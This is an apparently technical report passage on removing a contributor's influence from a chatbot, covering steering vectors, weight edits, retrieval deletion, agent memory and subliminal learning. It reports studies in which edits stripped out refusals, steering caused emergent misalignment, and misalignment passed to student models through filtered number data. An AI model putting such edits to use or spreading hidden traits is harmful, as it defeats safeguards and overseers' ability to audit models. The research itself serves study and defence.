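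Rereading does not remove text the model has already written. If the assistant has asked a daughter three times what her father wants, those questions are still part of the conversation, and the model may continue in the same manner. Only a new conversation avoids this, and the vector can still affect a new conversation that reuses a cache. Belitsky and colleagues note that operators can compute the cache for a system prompt (standing instructions that precede every conversation) once and reuse it. If the operator computed that cache with the vector on, the operator has to clear it as well.

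### Writing steering into the weights

A developer may prefer to build steering into the weights, for instance because it releases the model for others to download and can't control how they run it. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, explain why this requires a different operation. A weight matrix W turns its input z into Wz, which varies with z, so no change to W can add the same vector v for every input. A change to W can, however, scale the part of the output that lies along a chosen direction. If d is a direction of length 1, the edit is

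W′ = W − a·d·dᵀW

Each number in the row dᵀW measures how strongly one input pushes the output along d. Setting a to 1 removes that push, a smaller a weakens it, and replacing the minus sign with a plus strengthens it. Strengthening only scales what the model already does, so it cannot introduce a behavior the model lacks, as Glass and colleagues point out.

Someone who knows W′, d and a can undo a partial edit. Multiplying both sides by dᵀ gives dᵀW′ = (1 − a)·dᵀW, because dᵀd = 1. Dividing by 1 − a recovers dᵀW, and putting that back into the first equation gives

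W = W′ + (a/(1 − a))·d·dᵀW′

If d = (0.6, 0.8) and the matrix W has a single column, (2, 11), then dᵀW = 1.2 + 8.8 = 10. With a = 0.5, the edit subtracts 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4) and leaves W′ = (−1, 7). To reverse it, the developer computes dᵀW′ = −0.6 + 5.6 = 5 and adds 5 × (0.6, 0.8), which restores (2, 11).

With a = 1, the edit subtracts (6, 8) and leaves (−4, 3), for which dᵀW′ is zero. The formula then divides by zero, and no other formula can recover the original column from the edited one, because a column that started at (−1, 7) would also have ended at (−4, 3). To reverse the edit, the developer needs to have stored dᵀW beforehand, which for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix is only 4,096 numbers.

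When a is just below 1, the formula amplifies rounding error. At a = 0.99, it multiplies dᵀW′ and any rounding error in it by 99. The hospice association wants to strengthen a habit, which is easier to reverse. The formula is then W = W′ − (a/(1 + a))·d·dᵀW′, which works for any positive a. In either case, reloading a saved checkpoint is simpler, as it is for a merged adapter.

### After further training

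Glass and colleagues tested whether embedded steering survives further training. They used five models with 3 to 14 billion weights and made two separate edits to each. One removed or weakened the direction associated with refusing harmful requests, and the other strengthened a direction associated with brief answers. They then trained the edited models further, either by supervised fine-tuning on a general collection of instructions or by reinforcement learning from human feedback. These are the averages over the five models:

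| Measure | Original | Edited | Edited, then supervised fine-tuning | Edited, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 90% | 6% | 61% | 7% |
| Length of brief answers (tokens) | 107.8 | 60.7 | 68.6 | 59.4 |

The refusal edit lost an average of 69% of its effect across the models under supervised fine-tuning, and 2% under reinforcement learning. Glass and colleagues warn against comparing the two methods because the datasets and settings differed. For example, the supervised training ran for more than twice as many steps and used ten times the learning rate.

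The content of the training data probably explains more. Glass and colleagues estimate that about 0.1% of the supervised examples were refusals, which would be roughly 260 of 262,144. Few examples worked against brevity, and the brevity edit lost only 27% of its effect on average. Results also varied by model. SOLAR, with 10.7 billion weights, returned to its original behavior on both measures, while all three Llama models stayed about as brief as the edit had made them or became briefer.

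Across all 20 runs, further training reversed on average only about 0.4% of the strength that the edits had removed from or added to the weights along d. Even for refusals under supervised fine-tuning, where most of the behavior came back, the figure was about 1%. Training changed the weights along d almost three times as much as along a random direction, but mostly in a pattern that did not reverse the edit. Glass and colleagues infer that the models learned other ways to refuse, but did not identify them.

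This suggests that the state of the edit may not match the model's behavior, so undoing the edit need not undo its effect. This is an inference, since Glass and colleagues never tried reversing an edit after further training. Suppose an embedded edit raises the rate of the association's habit from 70% to 90%, and later training lowers it to 75% by other means while the edit stays intact. If the effects simply add up, reversing the edit would take the rate down to 55%, below where it started. Later training could also reinforce the habit elsewhere in the weights, in which case reversing the edit would leave much of it in place.

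The inverse formula also becomes unreliable after further training. If that training added an update U to the edited weights, applying the formula gives W + U + (a/(1 − a))·d·dᵀU. With a = 0.9, this makes the component of U along d ten times as large. A developer that saved the edit, a·d·dᵀW, can add it back and get W + U. But U came from training that began with the edited weights, so, as in Sweeney's analysis, the result is still not the counterfactual model.

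Glass and colleagues recommend steering at run time where possible, because the developer can recompute the vector after each round of training. This is also better for a contributor who may leave, as long as the developer trains the model with the vector off.

### How much of a value fits in a vector

Easy removal is worth little if a vector can't hold the contribution in the first place. Gröger and colleagues provide some evidence that it often can. They split what a trained low-rank adapter adds to a model into a constant part, which is the same for every input, and a part that varies:

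ΔW·z = ΔW·μ + ΔW·(z − μ)

Here ΔW is the adapter's change to a weight matrix, z is the matrix's input and μ is the average input. They then replaced the adapter with its constant part. This preserved 88% of the adapters' gain for four "traits" and 74% for two arbitrary rules that the models could only have learned from the training data, such as a table assigning a word to each letter.

The four traits tested were answering in French, talking like a pirate, writing as a grumpy critic and using bullet points. None of them is a value in the sense of weighing one consideration more heavily than another. They also apply to every question, whereas the association's habit applies to one subject. A constant vector can still have different effects on different subjects, because the model's layers process it together with the rest of the input. Gröger and colleagues also tested three simple operations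 on the input, including repeating it only if a condition held, and the constant part kept 92% of the gain on these. A vector may therefore capture the association's habit if the base model can already ask about a patient's wishes. It would probably capture new material, such as a detailed protocol for talking to relatives, less well.

How the developer obtains the vector greatly affects how well steering works. Gröger and colleagues also trained constant vectors directly, one per layer. For an eight-billion-weight Llama model, these contain 131,072 numbers in total. On the four traits, the trained vectors improved the match with the intended behavior by 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.20 for the best of three kinds of vector computed from activations, including the difference of means. An operator can switch off a trained vector just as easily as a computed one, so contributors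 can use the more effective kind and keep the right to withdraw.

Several contributors' vectors may be almost the same. In *VIAS*, Mittal, Anand and colleagues (2026) built vectors for 21 organizational values, such as integrity and innovation, by contrasting answers that followed all the values relevant to a situation with answers that violated them. The vectors mostly captured compliance in general, and the average cosine similarity between them was 0.91 to 0.94, where 1 means an identical direction.

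If an operator added 21 vectors of equal length, with a cosine similarity of 0.94 between each pair, the total push along any one of them would be 1 + 20 × 0.94 = 19.8 times its own length. Removing that vector would reduce the push to 18.8, a drop of about 5%. The departing contributor would hardly see a difference, as with the nurses' overlapping conversations.

Mittal and colleagues reduced the overlap by contrasting two answers to the same situation, one written with all the relevant values in the prompt and one with a single value left out. They still could not control each value separately. In two of three models, steering toward a value lowered compliance with it on average, and in the third the gain was less than half the average change in the other values. One of their methods for combining vectors also complicates withdrawal, because it processes the vectors in order and removes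 the part of each that overlaps with earlier ones. Removing an early contributor therefore means recomputing all the later vectors.

Vectors also tend to work best alongside written instructions. In Mittal and colleagues' tests, steering plus a prompt listing the relevant values gave the highest compliance in all three models, although the gain over the prompt alone was statistically significant in only one. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) also reports better results from combining prompts with steering or adapters, and found that using more than two value vectors at once tended to dilute their effects. A developer that combines vectors with prompts has to remove both the contributor's vector and the contributor's text in the prompt.

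### Effects on other behaviors

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured how steering each of about 50 behaviors changed a set of 67 behaviors in three models with 4 to 12 billion weights. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a statistically significant effect, or roughly 22 to 33 side effects per steered behavior. The typical effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, compared with about 0.007 for random vectors.

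These effects are hard to predict from the vectors. Steering one model toward thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more often, but steering it toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Cosine similarity can't predict this difference because it is the same whichever of the two vectors is used for steering, and the best similarity measure explained at most 23% of the variation. A developer therefore can't conclude that the association's vector doesn't affect refusals just because it points away from the refusal direction.

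Steering one value may affect related values in a more regular pattern. Schwartz's theory of basic values arranges values in a circle, with compatible ones side by side and conflicting ones opposite. In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) found that vectors computed from differences in activations tended to strengthen a value's neighbors and weaken its opposites. Vectors optimized to produce a chosen output steered the target value about as well but shifted other values less predictably. The trained vectors that hold more of a contribution might have the same drawback, though Gröger and colleagues did not test for it.

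Some side effects concern safety. *SteeringSafety* (2025) reports that suppressing refusals also worsened social behaviors such as sycophancy. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) found that a vector derived from one narrow task can cause misbehavior on unrelated subjects. *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a better result with a method that limits how much it changes the activations. The method controlled ten basic values without reducing performance or fluency, although a model can stay fluent and accurate while its other values shift.

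Switching off a run-time vector also ends its side effects, so if the association's vector had made the chatbot more cautious about drug doses, that caution would go too. Ong and colleagues' method can help anticipate such changes without steering the model, by estimating how a vector's influence spreads through the layers. It correctly predicted whether a behavior would increase or decrease in 68% to 78% of the cases it flagged as large. A developer could use these predictions to decide which behaviors to test before removing the association's vector.

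## Retrieval: deleting contributed text

The hospice association could have written a handbook for the chatbot to consult instead of supplying conversations for training. The developer would keep the handbook in a searchable collection and never train on it. Deleting the handbook would then end its influence on new conversations, as long as no copy or rewording of it remained where the chatbot could read it.

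### From handbook to answer

The developer splits the handbook into passages of a few hundred words. An embedding model converts each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which the developer stores in an index that makes similar embeddings quick to find. When a daughter asks whether her father should have more chemotherapy, the same embedding model converts her question, and the search finds the few passages with the most similar embeddings. The system copies their text into the language model's context with her question, and the language model writes its answer.

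Suppose the system fetches two passages per question. For the daughter's question, the association's passage has a similarity score of 0.82, one from the nurses' college has 0.79, and a drug leaflet has 0.74. The model receives the first two. After the association withdraws, the model receives the nurses' passage and the leaflet, as it would have if the association had never taken part.

A working system makes other copies along the way, so the association's text could remain in many places:

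| Place | What could remain | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Document store | The handbook, its passages and earlier versions | Delete them all |
| Index | Embeddings, and links between passages | Erase the entries and repair the links |
| Replicas and backups | Complete copies of the store and index | Delete them, or destroy the key that decrypts them |
| Caches | Fetched passages, finished answers, stored keys and values | Clear them |
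| Summaries | The handbook's advice in other words | Write them again without the handbook |
| Conversation logs | Passages in past contexts, and answers based on them | Delete the passages and decide what to do about the answers |
| Agent memory | Notes the chatbot wrote after reading the handbook | Withdraw the notes and rewrite them |

These copies can become inconsistent. Xu and colleagues describe a case in which someone deletes a record while a cache still holds its address. They recommend testing the whole system with retrieval on and off, with full caches, and again after rebuilding the index.

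### A datastore built for opting out

Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023), in *SILO Language Models*, designed a model to allow this kind of deletion. They trained its 1.3 billion weights only on public-domain or permissively licensed text. They kept riskier text, such as recent books and news, in a separate datastore, and owners could opt out by having their text removed.

They tested two ways of using the datastore. One puts retrieved passages in the model's context, as in the hospice example. The other, called kNN-LM, stores every token along with an embedding of the text before it. To predict the next token, the system looks up the stored contexts most similar to the current one and checks which tokens followed them. The final probability is

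λ·P_model + (1 − λ)·P_datastore

where λ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. Suppose λ is 0.5, the model gives the word "want" a probability of 0.2, and the datastore gives it 0.8. The result is 0.5. If deleting the association's text lowers the datastore's figure to 0.3, the result falls to 0.25.

On eight kinds of text that the training data covered poorly, kNN-LM closed 91% of the gap with Pythia, a similar-sized model trained mostly on riskier text. Putting passages in the context closed only 27%.

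To test opting out, Min and colleagues measured how well the model predicted each Harry Potter book. The average perplexity was 12.9 when the datastore held the other six books, 16.5 when it held none of them, and 17.4 with no datastore. Successful removal should raise perplexity to 16.5 rather than 17.4, because the remaining books in the datastore still help a little.

### Deleting from the index

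Many databases only mark an entry as deleted, because removing it would disturb the links that make searches fast. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) stored 5,000 Wikipedia passages in ChromaDB, a database for embeddings, and deleted 500 through its normal interface. Searches no longer returned them, but the researchers recovered all 500 embeddings from the index file.

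The researchers then used a model trained to turn embeddings back into text. It recovered 25.5% of people's names and 46.4% of places from 98 deleted biographical records, but almost nothing from real intensive-care notes. They attribute the poor recovery from the notes to a mismatch with the model's training text.

An embedding that searches can't return won't put the handbook into the model's context, so this leftover matters mainly if the handbook is confidential. It may also affect behavior slightly, since Chakraborttii and colleagues report that these hidden entries remain in the index's network of links and make live searches worse. Their remedy is to encrypt the embeddings and destroy the key on deletion, which reduced recovery to zero. An ordinary database deletion can leave the key readable on the disk, so the developer has to make sure it is properly destroyed.

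Some retrieval systems also build a graph of the names and facts in the passages, so a search can follow links from one passage to another. Allu (2026), in *Lightfoot*, reviewed 17 open-source systems of this kind. Only five could delete a document, and none documented or tested whether the graph left after a deletion matched one built without the document.

Allu's own system, also called Lightfoot, passes that test. It computes every entry from individual passages and never stores a description that a model wrote from several of them. Deleting 1,140 of 11,402 passages took 14 seconds and required no language model calls, and the resulting graph was identical to one built from the remaining passages. The same deletion in LightRAG took 3.7 hours and 2,187 model calls, because LightRAG rewrites the description of everything the deleted passages mentioned.

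In another system, HippoRAG 2, a small design choice can prevent exact removal. The system links each name to at most 100 similar names. Allu gave it 160 passages full of near-identical account names, then deleted a quarter of them. This left 7,558 links, compared with 8,123 in a graph rebuilt from the remaining passages. The system had removed links to deleted names without replacing them with links to the next most similar names. If the association's departure had the same effect, the nurses' passages could be harder to find than if the association had never joined.

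*C²U in RAG* (2026) steers the search away from a topic instead of deleting individual documents. In one test, the goal is to hide facts about an invented author's family or work while still finding other facts about the same author. In the hospice case, this would only suppress the contributed text, not delete it, and it could also hide the nurses' passages on end-of-life care.

### Notes that an agent has written

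Many chatbots also keep a long-term memory, most of which the model writes itself. Suppose the chatbot reads the handbook, asks the daughter what her father wants, and then saves a note: "Wants to stay at home. Discuss his wishes before treatments." A week later it copies the note into a profile of the family. Deleting the handbook leaves both the note and the profile unchanged.

*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) counts a deletion as correct only if it also removes everything the model derived from the deleted message. Existing systems fall well short of this standard. *AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that had seen a secret and then deleted it with matched agents that had never seen it. A single question recovered the secret from about two-thirds of the first group and from none of the second.

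Deleting related messages only partly removes a secret from an agent's memory. *MemCut* (2026) tested 456 secrets that an agent could also infer from other parts of its conversations. Even after ten further messages chosen by a model were deleted, 39% to 76% of the secrets could still be recovered from the remaining memory.

*Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) proposes LinEra, a system that makes derived notes unreadable without having to find them. It encrypts each note with a key computed from the keys of everything in the model's context when the model wrote the note. Destroying the handbook's key would therefore make it impossible to read any note written with the handbook in context, any later note based on those, or any of their backups.

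In a test of LinEra, researchers planted 71 secrets in long conversations, had a seven-billion-parameter model write the memory, and then deleted the messages containing the secrets. An attacker with all the files and current keys recovered 70 secrets after ordinary deletion, 67 when each item had its own independent key, and none with LinEra. Recording only the three most similar items as a note's sources still revealed the subject of 13 secrets.

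The drawback is that LinEra also deletes notes that have nothing to do with the secret. If a note depends on f messages and users delete a random share p of all messages, the chance of losing the note is about

1 − (1 − p)^f

If each message has a 1% chance of being deleted, a note based on four messages has a 3.9% chance of being lost, and one based on 180 messages has an 84% chance. In the experiment, deleting 1% of messages erased 73.0% of the notes when the model summarized whole sessions and reread its earlier notes, and 3.8% when it wrote notes from four messages at a time.

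A handbook would be a harder case than a random message, because the system might fetch it in every conversation about end-of-life care. LinEra would then lock every note from those conversations, including one about the father's allergy to morphine. Ameur and colleagues restore such notes by having the model rewrite them from the surviving messages. In their test of whole-session summaries, deletion reduced the question-answering score from 27.8 to 13.8, and rewriting brought it back to 27.9.

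Even this isn't complete counterfactual removal. Ameur and colleagues' proof depends on users' messages being independent of one another and of the deleted text, but the daughter talked about her father's wishes because the handbook had led the chatbot to ask. Her answer would remain after the handbook was deleted because it is her own message. Few people would want the developer to delete it, and nobody can work out what she would have said without the handbook.

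Rewriting also isn't always possible. In *MEMOREPAIR*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested six existing memory systems and found that 69.8% to 94.3% of the affected items stayed available after someone deleted, corrected or replaced their source. The paper's method withdraws all of these items at once and rebuilds those it can. After deletions, it restored 22.4% of the repairable items on one benchmark and 5.1% on another. It also needs a complete record of what each item came from, which a developer can't reliably reconstruct once the association has asked to leave.

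### Values already in the weights

*Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) notes that editing a retrieval collection controls what the model can read but leaves its internal knowledge intact. Deleting the handbook therefore doesn't change any tendency the base model already had to ask about the patient's wishes. That is the right result if the association contributed only the handbook. If the developer had also trained the model on the association's conversations, the effect of that training would remain too.

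The same problem arises if the developer trains the model with the collection attached. *Models Designed to Forget* (2026) tested image classifiers that combined trained weights with an editable memory. After the researchers deleted a tenth of the training examples from the memory, two of the designs still gave substantial evidence of which examples they had trained on. A design trained specifically for deletion came much closer to a model retrained without the deleted examples. As with an adapter, the hospice developer could avoid the problem by keeping the handbook and answers shaped by it out of safety training.

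### Whether the model finds and follows the text

A handbook has no effect on an answer unless the search fetches it and the model follows it. Allu examined 300 answers to questions that required facts from several passages. For 109 of the 183 wrong answers, the search failed to fetch at least one necessary passage. For the other 74, the model had every necessary passage but still answered incorrectly. Most of the missing passages were about subjects not named in the question.

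Retrieval could miss the association's handbook in the same way if the daughter asks only what a new drug costs. Searching by subject, like choosing adapters by subject, works poorly for a general value such as candor, so the developer would do better to put that value in the system prompt. Written values can work well once they are in the model's context, and in Mittal and colleagues' tests, adding steering vectors to a written list brought little reliable benefit.

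In long conversations, written guidance may lose influence as other text accumulates. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Inception*, propose storing the guidance as *latent memory* instead. The unmodified model reads the text once, and the system saves the resulting keys and values in a separate bank. During a conversation, selected attention heads, the units that look up information from earlier tokens, can read from this bank. Each selected head computes

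(1 − π)·u_conversation + π·u_guidance

where the two u terms are what it reads from the conversation and the bank, and π is the bank's share. The share varies with the current text, so the guidance can matter more in some places than in others, whereas a constant steering vector adds the same amount everywhere. Removing the bank sets π to zero.

Liu and colleagues compared latent memory with a written instruction and a steering vector. They gave each model a target style, preceded the conversation with a long stretch of text in the opposite style, and had another model rate how well the target style persisted, from 1 to 10. These are the scores with the longest opposing text, about 24,000 tokens:

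| Model | Target style | No guidance | Written instruction | Steering vector | Latent memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Warm | 8.96 | 9.06 | 8.94 | 8.91 |
| | Anxious | 4.69 | 4.88 | 6.05 | 6.27 |
| | Dismissive | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.68 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Warm | 7.72 | 8.70 | 8.29 | 7.92 |
| | Anxious | 6.12 | 6.46 | 6.16 | 6.50 |
| | Dismissive | 1.03 | 8.45 | 1.21 | 3.92 |

On Qwen3, the instruction to be dismissive had no effect when the opposing text was this long, although it had raised the score to 1.61 when the text was a third as long. On Llama, the written instruction was much stronger than latent memory for the same style. A developer therefore has to test the particular model. As in Gröger and colleagues' tests, the targets were styles, not values.

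Another of their experiments comes closer to revocation because it changed the guidance partway through a conversation. They subtracted the old style's rating from the new style's. Averaged equally over the six style changes and three conversation lengths they report for Qwen3, this difference was 0.75 when they swapped the latent bank, 0.84 when they supplied the new instruction as text, and 0.39 when they left the original written instruction in place and only the user asked for a change. Replacing text worked about as well as replacing a bank. Latent memory also lowered the rated quality of the replies, from 8.54 with the original written instruction to 7.75.

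Its clearest advantage is size. Liu and colleagues estimate that it takes 6 to 118 times less cache storage than the same guidance as text. But it adds another copy for the developer to delete. After detaching the bank mid-conversation, the developer also has to clear the cache, as with a steering vector. If the developer encodes two contributors' texts together, the numbers stored for the later text also depend on the earlier one, so each contributor needs a separate bank.

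Latent memory is also harder for a contributor to check. If the system logs complete contexts, the association can search them for its handbook, but a latent bank adds no text to the transcript. Liu and colleagues warn that someone could use latent memory to hide instructions, and they recommend disclosure and audit logs. A useful log for the association would record which banks were attached to each conversation and when the developer removed each bank.

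## What survives in later models and copies

A developer can delete a handbook, detach an adapter or set a steering vector to zero, but only in the systems it controls. Other models may already have learned from answers that the contribution shaped. Suppose the developer used the hospice-trained model to write training data for a successor, then used that successor to write training data for the next model. If the association withdraws now, its influence may remain in both later models and in any copies outside the company.

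### How a contribution spreads

If the developer published base+H+S, everyone who downloaded it has the full effect of the association's conversations and can merge it into other models. Averaging its weights with those of another model fine-tuned from the same base keeps half of every weight change the conversations made.

A model's outputs can also pass the contribution on. In *distillation*, a developer trains a *student* model to imitate the outputs of a *teacher*. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* that companies do this routinely to make smaller models or to reuse the best outputs of an earlier version. If the outputs include answers about end-of-life care, the student learns the association's habit from explicit examples. The developer may also keep this synthetic data and train on it again years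 later.

Conversations with users are a less obvious way the association's habit can reach later models. Deleting the chatbot's own messages before training still leaves the daughter's answers, which the habit prompted, just as with an agent's memory.

A model can even pass on a bias by selecting training data that it didn't write. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) studies a method that selects pairs from an existing set of preference judgments. A model scores each pair by how much a prompt such as "You really love owls" makes it favor the preferred answer over the rejected one. Student models trained on the highest-scoring pairs can acquire the preference for owls. If the developer used the hospice-trained model to choose or rank training data, the association's habit might spread in the same way.

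### Subliminal learning

Removing every answer about illness or death from the successor's training data may not be enough to protect it, because a model can pick up a trait from data that seems unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, a system prompt telling it that it loved owls, and had it continue 30,000 number sequences. They discarded completions that broke the required format and kept 10,000 of the rest. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on these numbers, without the owl prompt, and asked for its favorite animal in 50 different ways. It named the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before training. Numbers generated without the owl prompt had no comparable effect. Cloud and colleagues call this *subliminal learning*.

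Another of their experiments transmitted something closer to a value. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to write insecure code, which also made it behave badly on unrelated subjects, and used it as the teacher. This time the filter also removed 34 numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. The student gave misaligned answers to neutral questions almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of harmless teachers. The rate was about 8% when the teacher instead wrote solutions to school mathematics problems and the filter removed any that were wrong or suspicious.

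The effect can extend to skills as well as preferences and attitudes. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student model became better at counting letters by training on a skilled teacher's answers to general instructions.

Cloud and colleagues prove that some transfer is almost unavoidable when teacher and student start from the same weights. Suppose training has moved the teacher's weights by a small step Δ, and the student now takes a small step toward imitating the teacher's output on an unrelated input. If J is the matrix of derivatives of that output with respect to the weights, the two outputs differ by about JΔ. With a squared-error loss, the student moves in the direction JᵀJΔ, and

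Δᵀ(JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|²

which is never negative. The student's step therefore points at least partly in the teacher's direction, except in the rare case where the product is zero.

For example, suppose the teacher's two weights have moved by (2, 1), and the output on a number prompt is the first weight minus the second. The teacher's output is now 1 higher than the student's. The student can match it by moving its weights by (0.5, −0.5). This moves its second weight away from the teacher's, but the overall distance between their weights still falls from 2.24 to 2.12.

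When a student has different starting weights, training also corrects its other differences from the teacher, so a training step need not move the student in the direction of the teacher's change. This fits the experiments, in which most pairs of different models did not reliably transmit preferences. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly share their starting weights, did transmit them reliably.

These results weaken the case for contributions that are easy to remove. The owl preference came from a system prompt, which an operator can delete instantly, but deleting it would not reverse the change in the student's weights. A deleted handbook's influence could likewise persist in another model if the developer had trained that model on answers written with the handbook.

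### What the student learns

Researchers disagree about how numbers can carry a preference for owls. An early proposal was that some words and numbers are entangled, so that raising the probability of "owl" also raises the probability of certain numbers, and raising the probability of those numbers does the same for "owl". But *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) cites later work in which student models still learned the preference without the entangled numbers. That work traced the signal to a few positions in the text where teacher models with different biases would choose different next tokens.

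Blank and colleagues propose that the student learns a steering vector. They found that an owl prompt shifts the teacher's activations mostly in one direction, and that training on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's activations in a similar direction. When they removed that direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, almost no preference passed to the student. Undoing the shift in a trained student removed more than half of the behavior. Their proposal is compatible with the previous explanation, which concerns where the signal is in the data.

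They also found that students learn the vector of any steered teacher, even if the vector is random, but only a meaningful vector changes what the student says about other subjects. So if the association had contributed a steering vector, switching it off would not remove it from a student trained on the steered teacher's answers.

### Whether the effect depends on adapters

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect is too fragile to transfer traits between models reliably. It was strongest at intermediate adapter ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. One student was trained with a system prompt that called it ChatGPT. It named the wolf in 97.9% of answers under that prompt, but in 0.9% under Qwen's default prompt.

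Feng and colleagues found that the pattern across ranks came from using one learning rate for every adapter. When they tuned the rate for each adapter, the lowest ranks transmitted the preference most strongly. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, the student's answer was "cat" 87% of the time with a rank-1 adapter and 3% of the time with full fine-tuning. But with 500,000 different sequences, full fine-tuning also transmitted the preference strongly. Repeating a small dataset many times did not have the same effect. Full fine-tuning therefore offers little protection to a developer with a large synthetic dataset.

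The shared-base condition also turns out to be less strict than Cloud and colleagues' results suggested. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained many small students on numbers and counted how many preferred the target animal more than every control student did:

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them (percentage points) |
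|---|---|---|
| Same model (Pythia) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer between unrelated models is possible but usually much weaker. The strongest cases in Pythia often followed long training that also damaged the student's general language ability.

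Tang and colleagues found more consistent transfer with a different kind of distillation, in which the student writes the text and learns from the teacher's probabilities for each next token. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. The signal was partly visible, because the teacher gave higher probabilities to animal words even where the text contained none. In one test between models of different sizes, removing animal names from the training objective eliminated almost all the transfer.

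### Traits over many generations

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, followed one trait, a preference for owls, through ten generations of models. They fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5-7B to name owls when asked to choose an animal, and had it continue number sequences. They then trained a fresh copy of the same base model on the filtered numbers, and that copy wrote the numbers for the next one. They ran three such lineages.

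The original teachers mentioned owls in every answer. The rate fell to 55.6% in the first generation and 21.1% in the tenth, while the untreated base model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. On average, each generation kept 86% of the previous one's rate between generations one and five, and 93% between five and ten. These figures may overstate how well traits survive, because Vo and colleagues chose two of the three lineages because their teachers' data mostly passed the filter. A fourth lineage ended because its teacher wrote mostly text instead of numbers, leaving little to train on.

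A model could also retain the preference without expressing it. When Vo and colleagues removed Qwen's default system prompt, the tenth-generation models named owls in none of 180 answers. Yet on every test question, their activations were still shifted in the direction that distinguished the original teachers from the base model. The researchers then measured how each tenth-generation model's activations differed from the base model's, and added that difference to the base model as a steering vector. The base model then mentioned owls in 18.9% of answers, even without a system prompt.

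In ordinary distillation, the training text can show the trait openly. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested seven such traits, including sycophancy, superstitious optimism and cynicism about human nature, in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. When each training cycle started again from the original model, traits mostly held steady or faded. With enough data, a mystical and effusive tone lasted for at least 20 cycles. Traits rarely grew stronger, and when they did, the writing usually became less coherent.

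Roe and colleagues got a different result from repeated preference training, in which they kept training the same weights to prefer the latest model's answers over the original model's. Superstitious optimism and the effusive tone grew stronger with each cycle and became extreme in some runs. Restarting from the original model each time mostly prevented this. A developer that keeps updating a chatbot from users' preferences could therefore end up with a stronger version of the habit than the association contributed.

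### Withdrawing after two generations

Vo and colleagues' averages imply that a second-generation model would mention owls in about 48% of answers (0.556 × 0.86). If the hospice habit faded in the same proportion, about 10 of the 20 percentage points that the conversations added would remain, and the second-generation model would ask about the patient's wishes roughly 80% of the time instead of 70%. This estimate is rough because nobody has measured such a habit over several generations, and the owl teachers had a much stronger and simpler trait.

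That estimate also assumes that the developer filtered out everything related to the habit. If the successors trained on the chatbot's answers about end-of-life care, Roe and colleagues' results suggest that most of the increase could remain.

Counterfactual removal has to rebuild the models in order. The developer builds base+S, has it write new training data, trains a new first successor on that data, and uses this successor to write data for the second. Deleting the end-of-life answers from the existing datasets takes less work but doesn't achieve counterfactual removal. It can leave hidden signals in the other answers, and it removes answers on the subject that base+S would also have written.

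### Detecting and limiting transfer

Cloud and colleagues searched the training data for signs of the trait using human inspection, a judge model, and a model shown the data in its context, but none of these reliably revealed it. According to *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026), most of the tested methods for estimating each token's influence on the student identified the most influential tokens, but training on the tokens rated least influential did not always transmit less of the trait than training on a random selection.

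Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, offer a possible reason. They scored each example by how much more probable the biased prompt made it. The scores correlated at only 0.05 to 0.27 with the immediate effect of training on single examples. When they grouped examples by score and trained for 200 steps, the correlation was 0.77 to 0.85. The transfer seems to build up from many weak effects, so no small set of examples accounts for it.

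Examining the trained student can work better. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports almost perfect detection of preferences for a single word, with scores of 0.999 and 0.996 for two models (0.5 is chance). The same procedure failed on a broader behavior that did not depend on one word, and the association's habit is probably more like that behavior. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) instead presents a way to express what the student has learned as a readable prompt.

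Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, present STIFLE, a method for finding a trait that a teacher model has passed to its students, without knowing what the trait is. They have one teacher write datasets for several unrelated tasks, train a separate student on each, and compare the students' weight changes. The tasks require different skills in different amounts, but the teacher's trait should appear about equally in every student's changes. STIFLE therefore looks for a direction along which the weight changes have a large average relative to their variance.

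Suppose three students' weights move by 0.9, 1.2 and 0.9 along the trait's direction, and by 2, 6 and 10 along the direction of a useful skill. The average movement is 1 for the trait and 6 for the skill. The variances are 0.02 and 10.7, so dividing each average by its variance gives 50 for the trait and about 0.56 for the skill.

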